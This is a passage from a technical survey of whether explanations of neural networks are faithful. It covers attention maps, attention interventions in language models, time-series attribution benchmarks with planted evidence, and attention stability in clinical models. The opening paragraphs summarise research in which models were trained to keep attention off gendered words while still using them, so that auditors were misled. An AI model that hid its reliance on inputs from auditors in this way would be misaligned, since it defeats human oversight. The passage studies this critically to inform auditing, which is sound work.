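Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, examined whether a developer could deliberately make attention weights misleading. They trained models on tasks where certain words help to predict the answer, such as "he" and "she" in short biographies, and added a penalty for attending to these words. In most cases, attention on the words fell to almost nothing and accuracy hardly changed. Models without access to these words did worse, so the penalized models must still have been using them.

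Three graduate students looked at attention maps from models that classified people as surgeons or physicians, partly by gender. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention maps and none when they saw manipulated ones, although the models were equally accurate. They rated the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, not far below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary maps. Maps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's got 1.00 because they tended to put all the weight on one meaningless word.

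Three people are a very small sample, but the result about the models doesn't depend on them. Given that result, an attention map is poor evidence in an audit when the developer has a reason to hide something. The result isn't evidence that attention maps hide anything after ordinary training, which doesn't reward a model for keeping its attention away from useful words.

### Raising attention in language models

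All of these experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and nearly all used small recurrent classifiers, though Pruthi and colleagues also included BERT. The 2026 overview *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes how transformer researchers have since moved from reading attention to changing it, and presents the early disputes as one reason for the shift.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation helps language models keep track of earlier text. They had some reason to think it does, because at 16 of the 21 distances they tried in OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions before a word harmed the prediction of that word more than replacing the same number of content words.

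Their intervention adds a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of each of these function tokens, in every head and layer, before the softmax:

$$\alpha_j \propto \exp\big(e_j + \delta\, \mathbf{1}[j \text{ is a function token}]\big)$$

With $\delta = 2$, the average weight on function tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). These percentages are relative to the original weights, not shares of all attention. After confirming that the weights had changed, Dangal and Shakya checked whether the models made better use of context.

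The models mostly did not improve. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got worse by 0.3 points at distances of 40 to 90, leaving little net change over the whole range. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by as much as 5 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing without controlling it, and that function tokens help through what their hidden states contain.

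Another of their experiments fits this reading. Inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random content words. At 80 tokens, the probability of the correct word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words. An inserted comma adds a new hidden state, whereas the bias only changes how much weight existing ones get. However, the random words were inserted at random positions, so some of the difference may come from position.

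There are two reasons to be cautious about the null results. Dangal and Shakya verified the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more. The change was also surprisingly small, a rise of 16 to 24%. As *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out, adding a constant to an attention score is the same as multiplying the weight before rescaling, and for $\delta = 2$ the factor is about 7.4. In a single head, that would raise the weight on function tokens by so little only if they already held around 80% of it. Either they did, or the average over all heads hides much larger and smaller changes in particular heads.

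Dangal and Shakya cite a comparison of two models as their best evidence that fading attention doesn't determine retrieval, but it seems to support the opposite conclusion. They gave the models four invented facts and counted how often the right name ranked above three distracting ones, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention fades faster with distance in the LLaMA model, so its lower score is what we would expect if fading attention did matter. Better evidence for their view is that both models improved as the distance grew and attention fell, with OPT-1.3B rising from 36.0% at 10 tokens. Even that is uncertain, because the gaps between the facts grew as well.

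Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026), in *Concept-Grounded Attention*, show why such a study needs a control with the intervention switched off. They added a mechanism meant to direct a language model's attention towards the concepts needed to answer a question. Those concepts received 2.76 times as much attention as irrelevant ones whether the mechanism was on or off, so measuring the ratio only with it on could have wrongly suggested that it worked. The learned bias was about 10,000 times smaller than the attention scores it was supposed to alter, and no answers changed.

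Other interventions on attention do change what language models write. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) edit the key vectors of text that the user has marked as important, which raises its attention scores. This improved results on following instructions and on questions where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Li and colleagues boost text that matters for the task, and only in heads whose keys respond to whether a passage is relevant, mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Dangal and Shakya boosted every comma and preposition in every head. Together, the two studies suggest that some attention weights in language models strongly affect the output and many hardly affect it, a difference that an average over all heads cannot show.

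### The weight on a word and the word itself

Pruthi and colleagues ran another test that separates the influence of a weight from that of an input. They built a dataset of biographies labelled by their pronouns, so a model can be fully accurate only by using the pronouns. They trained a recurrent model to keep its attention off the pronouns, then set any remaining weight on them to zero. The model still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, because its encoder had already copied the pronoun information into the hidden states of neighbouring words. The accuracy of a model without an encoder fell to about 50%.

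Anyone who judged the recurrent model by this intervention alone would conclude that the pronouns didn't matter, though they decided the answer. The same difficulty affects current work on language models that reason in steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates the effect of an earlier step by setting the attention on it to zero and rescaling the rest. The paper notes that this is an approximation, since the model computed its internal vectors for the later steps with the removed step still present.

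Changed predictions can also be misinterpreted. Tutek and Šnajder's diabetes model stopped finding diabetic patients, which showed that its predictions depended on where the attention weight fell. It didn't prove that the words with the largest weights were responsible, because each word's hidden state also contains information from other words. Likewise, setting the attention on hour 17 of an ICU record to zero tests whether the prediction depends on that hour's hidden state. Testing whether it depends on the lactate result from hour 17 requires changing the result in the record and running the encoder again.

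## Tests on time series with planted evidence

Changing one lactate result doesn't show what else an attention map has missed, and nobody has a complete list of what matters in a real record. Researchers can have a complete list if they generate the data themselves. They decide which time steps and channels (measured variables) determine the outcome, train a model on the data, and check whether the explanation highlights those values.

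### A generator with a known answer

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, built a generator of this kind. Each example is a window of 96 steps in 4 channels, and the task is to forecast the next 24 steps. For every channel $c$, a fair coin $z_c$ decides whether the window contains a "driver", an event that changes the future. The window $X$ and the future $Y$ are

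$$X[t,c] = \mu_c + s_c\big(\phi_c(t+u) + b_c(t) + z_c\, r_c(t) + \varepsilon\big)$$

$$Y[t,c] = \mu_c + s_c\big(\phi_c(t+96+u) + z_c\, g_c(t) + \varepsilon'\big)$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $s_c$ are a random level and scale, $\phi_c$ is a fixed 24-step cycle with a random starting point $u$, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are noise. The background $b_c$, a mixture of sine waves, appears in the window but not in the future, so it is irrelevant by design. In the simplest version, the driver $r_c$ is a bump lasting 6 steps, and $g_c$ is its effect on the future. The answer key marks only the steps of the bump, on average 12 of the 384 cells, or about 3%.

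One of the two harder versions replaces the bump with a 24-step ramp. The other adds a decoy, a weaker and noisier copy of the bump elsewhere in the same channel. The decoy also helps predict the future, though less well than the original, and the answer key leaves it out.

Every shape averages to zero over the window. Otherwise, a model could detect the bump from the channel's average without locating it.

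### Scoring the match

Suppose an explanation gives each cell a score between 0 and 1. At a threshold $\tau$, precision $P(\tau)$ is the share of cells scoring at least $\tau$ that are planted, and recall $R(\tau)$ is the share of planted cells that score at least $\tau$. Three summaries are common:

$$\mathrm{AUP} = \int_0^1 P(\tau)\, d\tau, \qquad \mathrm{AUR} = \int_0^1 R(\tau)\, d\tau$$

and AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. AUPRC depends only on how the cells rank, and a random ranking scores about the planted share. Some papers use AUROC instead, with the planted cells as the positive cases.

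AUP and AUR also depend on the size of the scores. Take two planted cells with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two others with 0.5 and 0.1. AUPRC is about 0.83, AUP 0.68 and AUR 0.60. Halving every score leaves the ranking and AUPRC alone but halves the other two. In fact AUR is simply the average score of the planted cells:

$$\mathrm{AUR} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{(t,c) \in A} m_{t,c}$$

where $A$ is the set of planted cells and $m_{t,c}$ the explanation's score. An explanation that gives every cell a 1 therefore has a perfect AUR, and uniformly random scores get about 0.5. High AUR on its own is no evidence that an explanation found anything.

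### The right hour, the wrong measurement

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) ran the founding experiment in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They generated 70 datasets, each with 50 features over 50 time steps, using seven kinds of background noise. In most of them, they encoded the label in a block of cells by adding 1 to every cell for the positive class and subtracting 1 for the negative class. The block could be in the middle, vary in position, or cover only a few time steps or a few features.

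They trained an LSTM, an LSTM variant that attends to earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, and reported results only for models with over 95% accuracy. They then applied ten post-hoc methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, several methods related to SHAP, and methods that blank or shuffle features.

Most combinations failed in the same way. They often found the right time steps but marked nearly every feature at those steps as important, so recall across features was very high and precision very low. In a hospital record, such a map would correctly pick out hour 17 but highlight lactate, temperature and heart rate, even if only one of them mattered.

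The choice of network mattered more than the choice of explanation method. For the LSTM, deleting the cells that a method ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as deleting cells at random. But an ordinary image network, given the whole series as a picture, produced gradients that separated the informative features from the rest.

Because Ismail and colleagues knew how the data were generated, they could replace deleted cells with fresh draws from the original noise, which avoids the usual objection that deletion creates inputs unlike the training data. Even so, the methods with the steepest falls in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall. This may be partly because each step deleted the top cells accounting for a fixed share of the total importance, which removes many more cells when a method spreads importance thinly than when it concentrates it.

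Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, separates the two questions. With $R(X)$ the original importance map, it masks one time step at a time and measures how much the whole map changes:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{i,t'} \big| R_{i,t'}(X) - R_{i,t'}(X_{-t}) \big|$$

For steps where $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, the procedure does the same for each feature, then multiplies the time score and feature score to get each cell's final score. Ismail and colleagues report much better maps for several methods. With 50 steps, 50 features and 10 steps above the threshold, however, one explanation requires computing about 550 extra importance maps. The procedure also cannot recover a driver that the time scores miss.

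### From FIT to TimeX

Later methods choose the replacement for a missing value more carefully. FIT (Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2020) draws it from a model of that measurement's plausible values given the rest, and scores the measurement by how far the predicted distribution moves. WinIT (Leung and colleagues, 2023) adds up the effect over a window of later predictions, so it can detect a reading whose influence is delayed.

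TimeX (Queen and colleagues, 2023) trains a selector instead. It also trains a copy of the classifier on masked series, so that they are no longer unfamiliar inputs, and trains it to behave like the original. This requires access to the original's parameters. The selector could also encode the prediction in its choice of masks, because the copy can adapt to them.

### TimeX++ and its generated series

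Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TIMEX++*, start from two examples in which the plain information bottleneck prefers a bad explanation.

In one of them, a series consists of independent values of −1 or 1, and the label is 1 when the $n$th value is positive. A sensible explanation shows that value. But a selector could instead show any −1 when the label is 1 and any 1 when the label is 0. The value shown would also reveal the label perfectly and carry one bit, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the objective cannot distinguish the two selections. Their count leaves out the position of the value, which carries further information about the series. The objective would therefore penalise this selector somewhat more than they suggest, but would still reward it for predicting the label.

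In the other example, the first $n-1$ values are coin flips and the $n$th is their sum plus continuous noise. The label depends only on whether the $n$th value exceeds $n/2$, but a continuous number carries infinitely many bits, so the bottleneck's information penalty favours showing all the coin flips instead. Penalising information is therefore a poor way to get short explanations when the best evidence is one precise measurement.

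TimeX++ therefore replaces both terms. For compactness it penalises the mask's keep-probabilities, and for informativeness it asks whether the original classifier $f$ gives the same output on a series built from the explanation. Building that series takes two steps. TimeX++ first fills the gaps with noise $b$ that has the right average and spread for each cell:

$$\tilde X^r = M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot b$$

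A small network then turns the mask and the original series into a more realistic version, $\tilde X = \Psi(M, X)$. The full loss is

$$L = \mathrm{JS}\big(f(X), f(\tilde X)\big) + \alpha L_M + \beta \big( L_{\mathrm{KL}} + L_{dr} \big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions. $L_M$ combines the penalty on the keep-probabilities with a penalty on scattered selections. $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ keeps the generated series close to the distribution of real series, and $L_{dr}$, a squared distance, keeps the generated series close to the noise-filled version.

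The weak point is that $\Psi$ receives all of $X$, including the cells that the mask hides. It could copy the hidden values into $\tilde X$, and the classifier would then give the right answer whatever the mask selected. Only $L_{dr}$ discourages this. When Liu and colleagues removed that term, AUPRC fell from 0.891 to 0.194 on one dataset and from 0.759 to 0.069 on another. They attribute the drop to the missing reference series, but a generator that ignores the mask would have the same effect. AUR on the second dataset rose from 0.391 to 0.628 even though AUPRC fell, so AUR is not very informative by itself.

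The main tests use four synthetic datasets that Queen and colleagues designed for TimeX, with 50 or 200 steps, up to four channels and four classes. A fifth dataset contains real electrocardiograms. The table gives AUPRC for a transformer classifier.

| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 | 0.418 |
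| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 | 0.328 |
| WinIT | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.281 | 0.167 | 0.305 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.472 |
| TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.947 | 0.660 |

The ECG scores measure how well explanations match the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat where arrhythmias can show. This signal wasn't planted, and a classifier could use another part of the trace, so the scores reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness.

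The ranking also changes with the classifier. For a convolutional network on FreqShapes, Integrated Gradients scored 0.991 and TimeX++ 0.913. For an LSTM on SeqComb-MV, TimeX++ scored highest, but only 0.405. The answer key is the same for all three architectures, although they may well have learned to use different cells.

### Counterfactuals inside the mask

In their August 2026 extension of TimeX++, Zheng and colleagues add counterfactuals, which are edited series that make the classifier choose a different class. An unrestricted search tends to find faint noise that fools the classifier without resembling the other class. They confine the edit to the mask:

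$$\tilde X_{cf} = X + M \odot E$$

where a network proposes the change $E$, and a further penalty during training discourages changes elsewhere. On recordings of brain activity from epilepsy research, this produced the requested class 94.6% of the time while editing 14% of each record. CoMTE, which borrows stretches from real examples, always succeeded but replaced nearly the whole record. On electrocardiograms the new method edited only 8% of cells and succeeded 84.8% of the time, but its edits were large: the reported L2 distance from the original was 0.767, against 0.380 for CoMTE.

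Zheng and colleagues go too far in describing such edits as causal verification of the attribution. Writing a convincing seizure into a quiet stretch of a recording may well change the predicted class, but this wouldn't show that the quiet stretch had produced the original prediction. The counterfactual version also trains its own selector, with a sparser target than the attribution version, so a successful edit doesn't directly test the attribution mask. A useful control would be to allow the same edits inside a random mask of equal size.

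### A forecaster that selects its own evidence

IB-Forecast, the model for which Zheng, Cheng and colleagues built their generator, doesn't explain another network. It makes the forecast from the cells it selects. For each channel it removes the window's average and scale, subtracts a learned daily cycle, and cuts what remains into patches. A gate network opens or closes each patch, and a simple readout forecasts from the open ones before the model restores the level and the cycle. A closed gate therefore stands for "this channel followed its usual pattern", which is a more sensible notion of absence than a zero. Training minimises

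$$\| \hat Y - Y \|^2 + \beta \sum_{p,c} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{p,c} \,\|\, \pi_0\big) + \lambda_b (\bar\pi - \rho)^2 + \lambda_{tv}\, \mathrm{TV}(m)$$

where $\pi_{p,c}$ is the probability that the gate for patch $p$ of channel $c$ opens, $\pi_0$ a reference probability, $\bar\pi$ the average, $\rho$ the share the user allows, and TV a count of switches between open and closed.

On standard forecasting datasets such as weather records, IB-Forecast opened 14 to 20% of patches and nearly matched the best opaque models. Its average squared error over five datasets was 0.344, against 0.343 for the strongest competitor, though it did 9% worse on a traffic dataset with 862 channels. Zheng and colleagues say that the design prevents closed patches from influencing the forecast. That is true of the readout, but closed patches can still influence the forecast through the gate network, which takes every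 patch as input, as most selectors do, and through the window's average and scale, which include their readings.

The table shows results on the planted data. PatchDecomp forecasts by adding up one contribution per patch. The attention-based explanation comes from the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) and is its attention over time multiplied by a learned weight for each channel. Both models explain their own forecasts, and the remaining methods explain IB-Forecast.

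| Method | AUROC, bump | AUROC, decoy | AUROC, ramp | AUR, bump | AUP, bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own gates | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.791 | 0.471 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 | 0.618 | 0.755 |
| TFT | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 | 0.180 | 0.193 |
| Blanking each patch | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 | 0.568 | 0.711 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 | 0.230 | 0.611 |
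| Dynamask | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.559 | 0.366 | 0.310 |
| Random scores | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.492 | 0.031 |

TFT's attention scores barely above chance. Zheng and colleagues link this to Jain and Wallace's findings, but the low score could mean either that the weights misrepresent a model that forecasts well using the bump, or that the model never learned to use the bump and the weights correctly reflect this.

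They also read IB-Forecast's AUR as a sign that it recovers most of the planted evidence, while methods that score single points find only fragments. But random scores have a higher AUR than Integrated Gradients or Dynamask, so the comparison mainly reflects how large each method's scores are. IB-Forecast's real advantage is in ranking, and it is small on the plain bump. This advantage comes with lower precision, because IB-Forecast tends to open extra patches around each event.

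### When the answer key is wrong about the model

Training rewards a model for using the planted cells, but a particular model may not use them, as the decoy experiment shows. When Zheng and colleagues lowered the information penalty $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.02, AUROC on the decoy data fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.09–0.36, far below the 0.5 expected from a random map, because the gates had opened on the decoy. The readout uses only open patches, so the map correctly showed where the forecast came from despite its low score.

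A post-hoc explainer that highlighted the true bump for that same model would score almost perfectly, even though the model had not used the bump. A selector trained on thousands of series might do this if it learned the general pattern of the data better than the behavior of one network.

For real datasets, IB-Forecast nearly always uses $\beta = 0.02$, the value at which its model selected the decoy in the planted test. That test shows that a strong enough penalty can make the model reject an inferior copy, but not that the models trained on real data do so.

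Answer keys can also mark more of the input than a model needs. In the ramp version, the future depends on how far the ramp rises, so a model could use only a few readings near the ramp's ends, but the key marks all 24 steps. Zheng and colleagues say this is why every method did badly on that version. In Ismail and colleagues' simplest data, each planted cell is shifted up or down by 1 and has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of $n$ such cells has the right sign with probability $\Phi(\sqrt n)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so three cells are enough for 96% accuracy. A network that used only three cells of a large block would pass the 95% filter, and a perfect explanation of it would have very low recall.

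Answer keys can also mark too little. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, test a classifier that adds up contributions from stretches of a series. Short patterns in their data define the class, and two of the four datasets also have a weak offset that runs along one whole channel and differs between classes. The key leaves the offset unmarked so that methods lose points for spreading importance over it, but the offset predicts the class, and a network may use it. AnchorMoE's lead in AUPRC over the best alternative was 0.23 and 0.13 on those two datasets, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 on the two with distractors unrelated to the class. The larger leads could come partly from other methods losing points for correctly showing that a network used the offset. Xie and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation of a poorly grounded model will show the model's reliance on background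 noise.

### Who sets the test

Most of these benchmarks come from researchers who were also promoting their own methods. Ismail and colleagues proposed rescaling in the paper that introduced their data, Queen and colleagues released their datasets with TimeX, and Xie and colleagues built theirs to test AnchorMoE. By contrast, TimeX++ performed best on data that another team had designed.

The IB-Forecast generator has a level, a scale and a 24-step cycle because the model has a component for each. The model also receives the position in the cycle, which TFT and PatchDecomp do not, and its patches are 6 steps long, the same length as the bump. Some choices helped competing methods. For example, Dynamask was told the true number of planted cells. None of this is improper, but it affects how to interpret a win for IB-Forecast, which can fairly be read as showing that the model works when the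 data have the structure it assumes.

### Checking what the model uses

High accuracy is necessary, since a network that hasn't learned the task can't be expected to use the planted cells, but the three-cell example shows that it isn't sufficient. A better check is to alter a window with the generator and run the trained model again, first removing the bump but keeping the background and noise, then keeping the bump and redrawing everything else. If the forecast changes with the bump but not with the rest, the answer key is a reasonable description of that model. Redrawing parts of the bump separately would show which of its steps the forecast depends on. The altered windows all come from the same process as the training data, which is rarely possible with hospital records.

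The published IB-Forecast comparison scores every method against the planted evidence. The post-hoc methods in its table could be tested more directly against the model they explained, because that model's gates show which patches the readout received.

An even simpler approach is to write the model by hand, as *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) does to test methods that score each input by itself. Suppose heart rate at hour 16, $x_1$, largely determines heart rate at hour 17, $x_2$. One model is $f_1 = \beta x_2$ and another is $f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$. Only $f_2$ uses hour 16 directly, so a good method should give $x_1$ a zero score under $f_1$ and a positive score under $f_2$.

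For a harder case, let $x_2$ equal $\delta x_1$ exactly, and take

$$f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma (x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

On real data the bracket is always zero, so $f_3$ and $f_1$ give identical forecasts. The paper argues that they should therefore get identical explanations.

| Score for $x_1$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the paper requires | 0 | Above 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
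| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime (SHAP adapted to time series) | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients easily separate $f_1$ from $f_2$, so correlation between hours was not enough to make them fail. They "fail" only on $f_3$, and whether that counts as a failure depends on the question being asked. The formula for $f_3$ contains $x_1$, and changing $x_1$ alone would change the output. A score of 0.20 is therefore accurate for the model as written but misleading about its behaviour on real patients, which is the distinction Chen and colleagues drew with BMI.

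The paper's criterion also fails in this case. It gives an input no credit if the output doesn't depend on that input once the others are known. When hour 17 is an exact multiple of hour 16, this is true of both hours, so neither gets any credit, although together they determine the forecast completely. According to the paper, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask come closest to meeting its conditions because they use more realistic replacements. But a perfect version of FIT would have the same problem here, because the only plausible value for hour 17 given hour 16 is the original one.

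## Attention in clinical time-series models

Real hospital records contain no planted signal that a faithful explanation should identify, so studies of attention in clinical models have relied on two other tests. One trains the same model many times to see whether each version attends to the same measurements. The other removes the highlighted measurements to see whether the prediction changes. A large retraining study from 2025 concluded that attention is unreliable, and a benchmark from 2026 recommended it, but they tested different things.

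Clinical authors often decide whether attention weights are faithful explanations by checking them against medical knowledge. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* says that work in clinical AI commonly conflates attention weights with importance scores. It then credits attention with "genuine interpretability" because the weights in one model matched the known effects of anaesthetics on brain waves. That match makes the weights a plausible explanation, but it doesn't show that they reflect how the model makes its predictions.

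### A thousand training runs

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) extended Jain and Wallace's doubts to medicine early on. Across two collections of records and five prediction tasks, attention made LSTMs substantially more accurate, but the paper concluded that treating the weights as explanations was unwarranted.

In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based LSTM on high-dimensional clinical time series, each from random starting parameters. The models predicted death and sorted patients into severity groups. For the same patient, attention differed significantly between versions, and plots of the weights showed no consistent focus on the same feature-time pairs (a particular measurement at a particular time). Wiegreffe and Pinter had seen similar variation with eight seeds on some text tasks.

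Clinical series give a network many ways to reach the same prediction. The MIMIC-III data that Yeo and colleagues used to test TI-SAE has 135 variables over 48 hours, or 6,480 possible cells. Three of the variables are glucose under different names, and three are blood pressures. Most readings also resemble the reading an hour earlier. With so many near-duplicates, small differences in the starting parameters could easily determine which one a network learns to use.

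Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is too unreliable to base clinical decisions on, and that its inconsistency challenges the assumption that it is faithful. Their results support the first conclusion more directly than the second.

### Two faithful maps that disagree

A bedside monitor measures heart rate from the electrocardiogram and pulse from a clip on the finger. In a patient with a regular rhythm, the two numbers are practically the same. Suppose two models process each measurement separately and compute

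$$s_A = 0.95\,x_{\mathrm{heart}} + 0.05\,x_{\mathrm{pulse}}, \qquad s_B = 0.05\,x_{\mathrm{heart}} + 0.95\,x_{\mathrm{pulse}}$$

where the coefficients are the attention weights. Whenever the two readings agree, so do the scores. The maps are opposites, yet both are right. If we set heart rate to zero and hold the weights fixed, model A's score falls by 95% and model B's by 5%, exactly as the maps suggest. The difference is also useful to know, because only model B will go badly wrong when the clip slips off the patient's finger.

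Disagreement between two models' attention maps would be evidence against faithfulness if the models used their inputs in the same way. Suppose one model gives heart rate a weight of 0.9 and a value of 1, and another gives it a weight of 0.3 and a value of 3. Heart rate contributes 0.9 to both scores, but it looks three times as important on the first model's map.

A large set of retrained models would make it possible to tell these cases apart. For patient $x$ and measurement $i$, let $\alpha_i^{(m)}$ be the attention weight in model $m$ and $\Delta_i^{(m)}$ the change in that model's prediction when someone replaces the measurement. The quantity to compute is the correlation across models:

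$$r_i = \mathrm{corr}_m\big(\alpha_i^{(m)},\ \Delta_i^{(m)}\big)$$

If $r_i$ is high, attention varies because the models rely on different measurements, and the attention maps reflect this correctly. If $r_i$ is near zero but the attention weights vary widely, we can infer little from that variation about which measurements the models use.

Even without this test, the instability means that researchers cannot present a single attention map as a finding about patients in general. A hospital also cannot assume that an audit of a model's attention still holds after routine retraining, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

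### Other explanation methods are unstable too

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment without attention. They used 873,710 electrocardiograms to train convolutional networks for nine diagnoses, with ten random starts for each, and applied 12 post-hoc attribution methods to the 90 models. Average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis, but for most methods the average correlation between attribution maps from different starts was only 0.41 to 0.65. The lowest average was 0.29, for Guided GradCAM, and the highest was 0.82, for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

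So the instability that Yadav and Subbian found is not unique to attention. The two studies don't show whether attention is more or less stable than the alternatives, because they used different models, data and measures of agreement.

Arends and colleagues treat the variation as a flaw in the attribution methods, citing a principle that functionally equivalent models should receive the same explanation. But their models were similarly accurate, not necessarily functionally equivalent, and Arends and colleagues suggest that different starts lead to different but equally valid internal representations.

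High consistency can also be misleading. Replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, made most methods' maps lose all resemblance to the originals. SmoothGrad's maps kept some resemblance even after all the parameters had been replaced, so part of its high consistency may come from the shape of the electrocardiogram, which doesn't depend on the model.

SmoothGrad still did best on a removal test, in which Arends and colleagues replaced the 30% of data points that each method ranked highest with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little noise. AUROC fell the most with SmoothGrad's ranking, to about 0.50, compared with about 0.75 for most methods and 0.92 for GradCAM. Good results on stability, dependence on the trained parameters or a removal test don't guarantee good results on the other two.

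### Averaging over an ensemble

If one training run gives an arbitrary map, an obvious response is to train several models and average. Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, rescale each model's map to run from 0 to 1. They then compute the mean and standard deviation at each time step $t$ over $M$ models:

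$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} r_t^{(m)}, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(r_t^{(m)} - \mu_t\big)^2}$$

A high mean with a low standard deviation indicates that a time step has high relevance in nearly all the models. The maps come from class activation mapping instead of attention. The networks average their last layer over time, so the score for a class is a sum with one term $r_t$ per time step. Each term depends on 13 neighbouring steps of the input, which blurs the map slightly.

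Wickstrøm and colleagues tested this on artificial series of 250 steps in which an upward or downward spike determined the class. The ensemble located the spike more accurately than single models did, and its maps changed less when the random initialization changed. They also applied the ensemble to detecting heart attacks from electrocardiograms and surgical infections from blood tests.

Some of the gain in consistency is simple arithmetic. If the maps from single models all have the same spread and correlate with each other at $\rho$, the averages of two separate ensembles correlate at

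$$\frac{M\rho}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.52$, the overall average in Arends and colleagues' study, the maps from two ensembles of ten models would correlate at about 0.92. The correlation would be this high whether the part the maps share reflected the models' reasoning or an artefact of the explanation method. The ensembles' more accurate location of the planted spike is therefore a more valuable result than the agreement between their maps.

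*Is Attention Interpretation?* gives a reason to try the same with attention. It tests models on unordered sets in which a few known members determine the label. The weights often reflected the members' importance, but some highly accurate models gave large weights to the wrong members. The paper calls these silent failures, because accuracy doesn't reveal them, and proposes ensembling. That should help if the failures occur in only some training runs, but if every run puts a large weight on an uneventful hour with a tiny value, the average map will highlight that hour too.

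Averaged attention weights don't necessarily describe the ensemble's prediction. Suppose hour 17 has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0 in one model, and a weight of 0.1 and a value of 3 in another. Multiplying the average weight, 0.5, by the average value, 1.5, gives a contribution of 0.75, but the actual average contribution is $(0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15$. Averaging the contributions avoids this error, provided that the ensemble averages its models' scores. If the hospital runs only one of the models, however, the averaged map doesn't describe the model in use.

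Wickstrøm and colleagues also offer a filter that sets a time step's relevance to zero when its standard deviation across models is above the patient's average. The filter would fail on duplicate signals. Suppose five of ten models rely entirely on heart rate, the other five rely entirely on pulse, and all ten ignore everything else. Both measurements then have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.53, far above the average over all cells, so the filter would remove both and the map would omit a signal that all ten models used. Grouping closely correlated measurements before averaging would prevent this, but the map would no longer show which measurement in a group a model prefers.

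### The PyHealth benchmark

The removal tests measure whether an explanation fits the model it came from, so disagreement between training runs doesn't lower its score. In March 2026, Fan and colleagues released the broadest clinical comparison involving attention, as part of the open-source toolkit PyHealth. They used MIMIC-IV to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained StageNet (a recurrent network), a transformer, and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer. The datasets contain between 137,778 and 220,853 samples, but some explanation methods were so slow that the researchers explained only about 1,000 random samples per task.

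They scored each explanation by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which gives 0.42 for the patient whose scores were 0.45 and 0.06. The product mostly tracks comprehensiveness. For example, an explanation with scores of 0.10 and 0.50 gets 0.05, while one with a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a perfect sufficiency score of 0 gets only 0.02.

The table shows how often the two best methods beat each alternative. Chefer and colleagues' version of gradient-weighted attention works only on the two architectures with attention, so it covers at most six model-task pairs. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through the layers, and GIM adjusts gradients for the way softmax redistributes attention.

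| Alternative | Gradient-weighted attention wins | Integrated Gradients wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | – | 2 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 of 6 | – |
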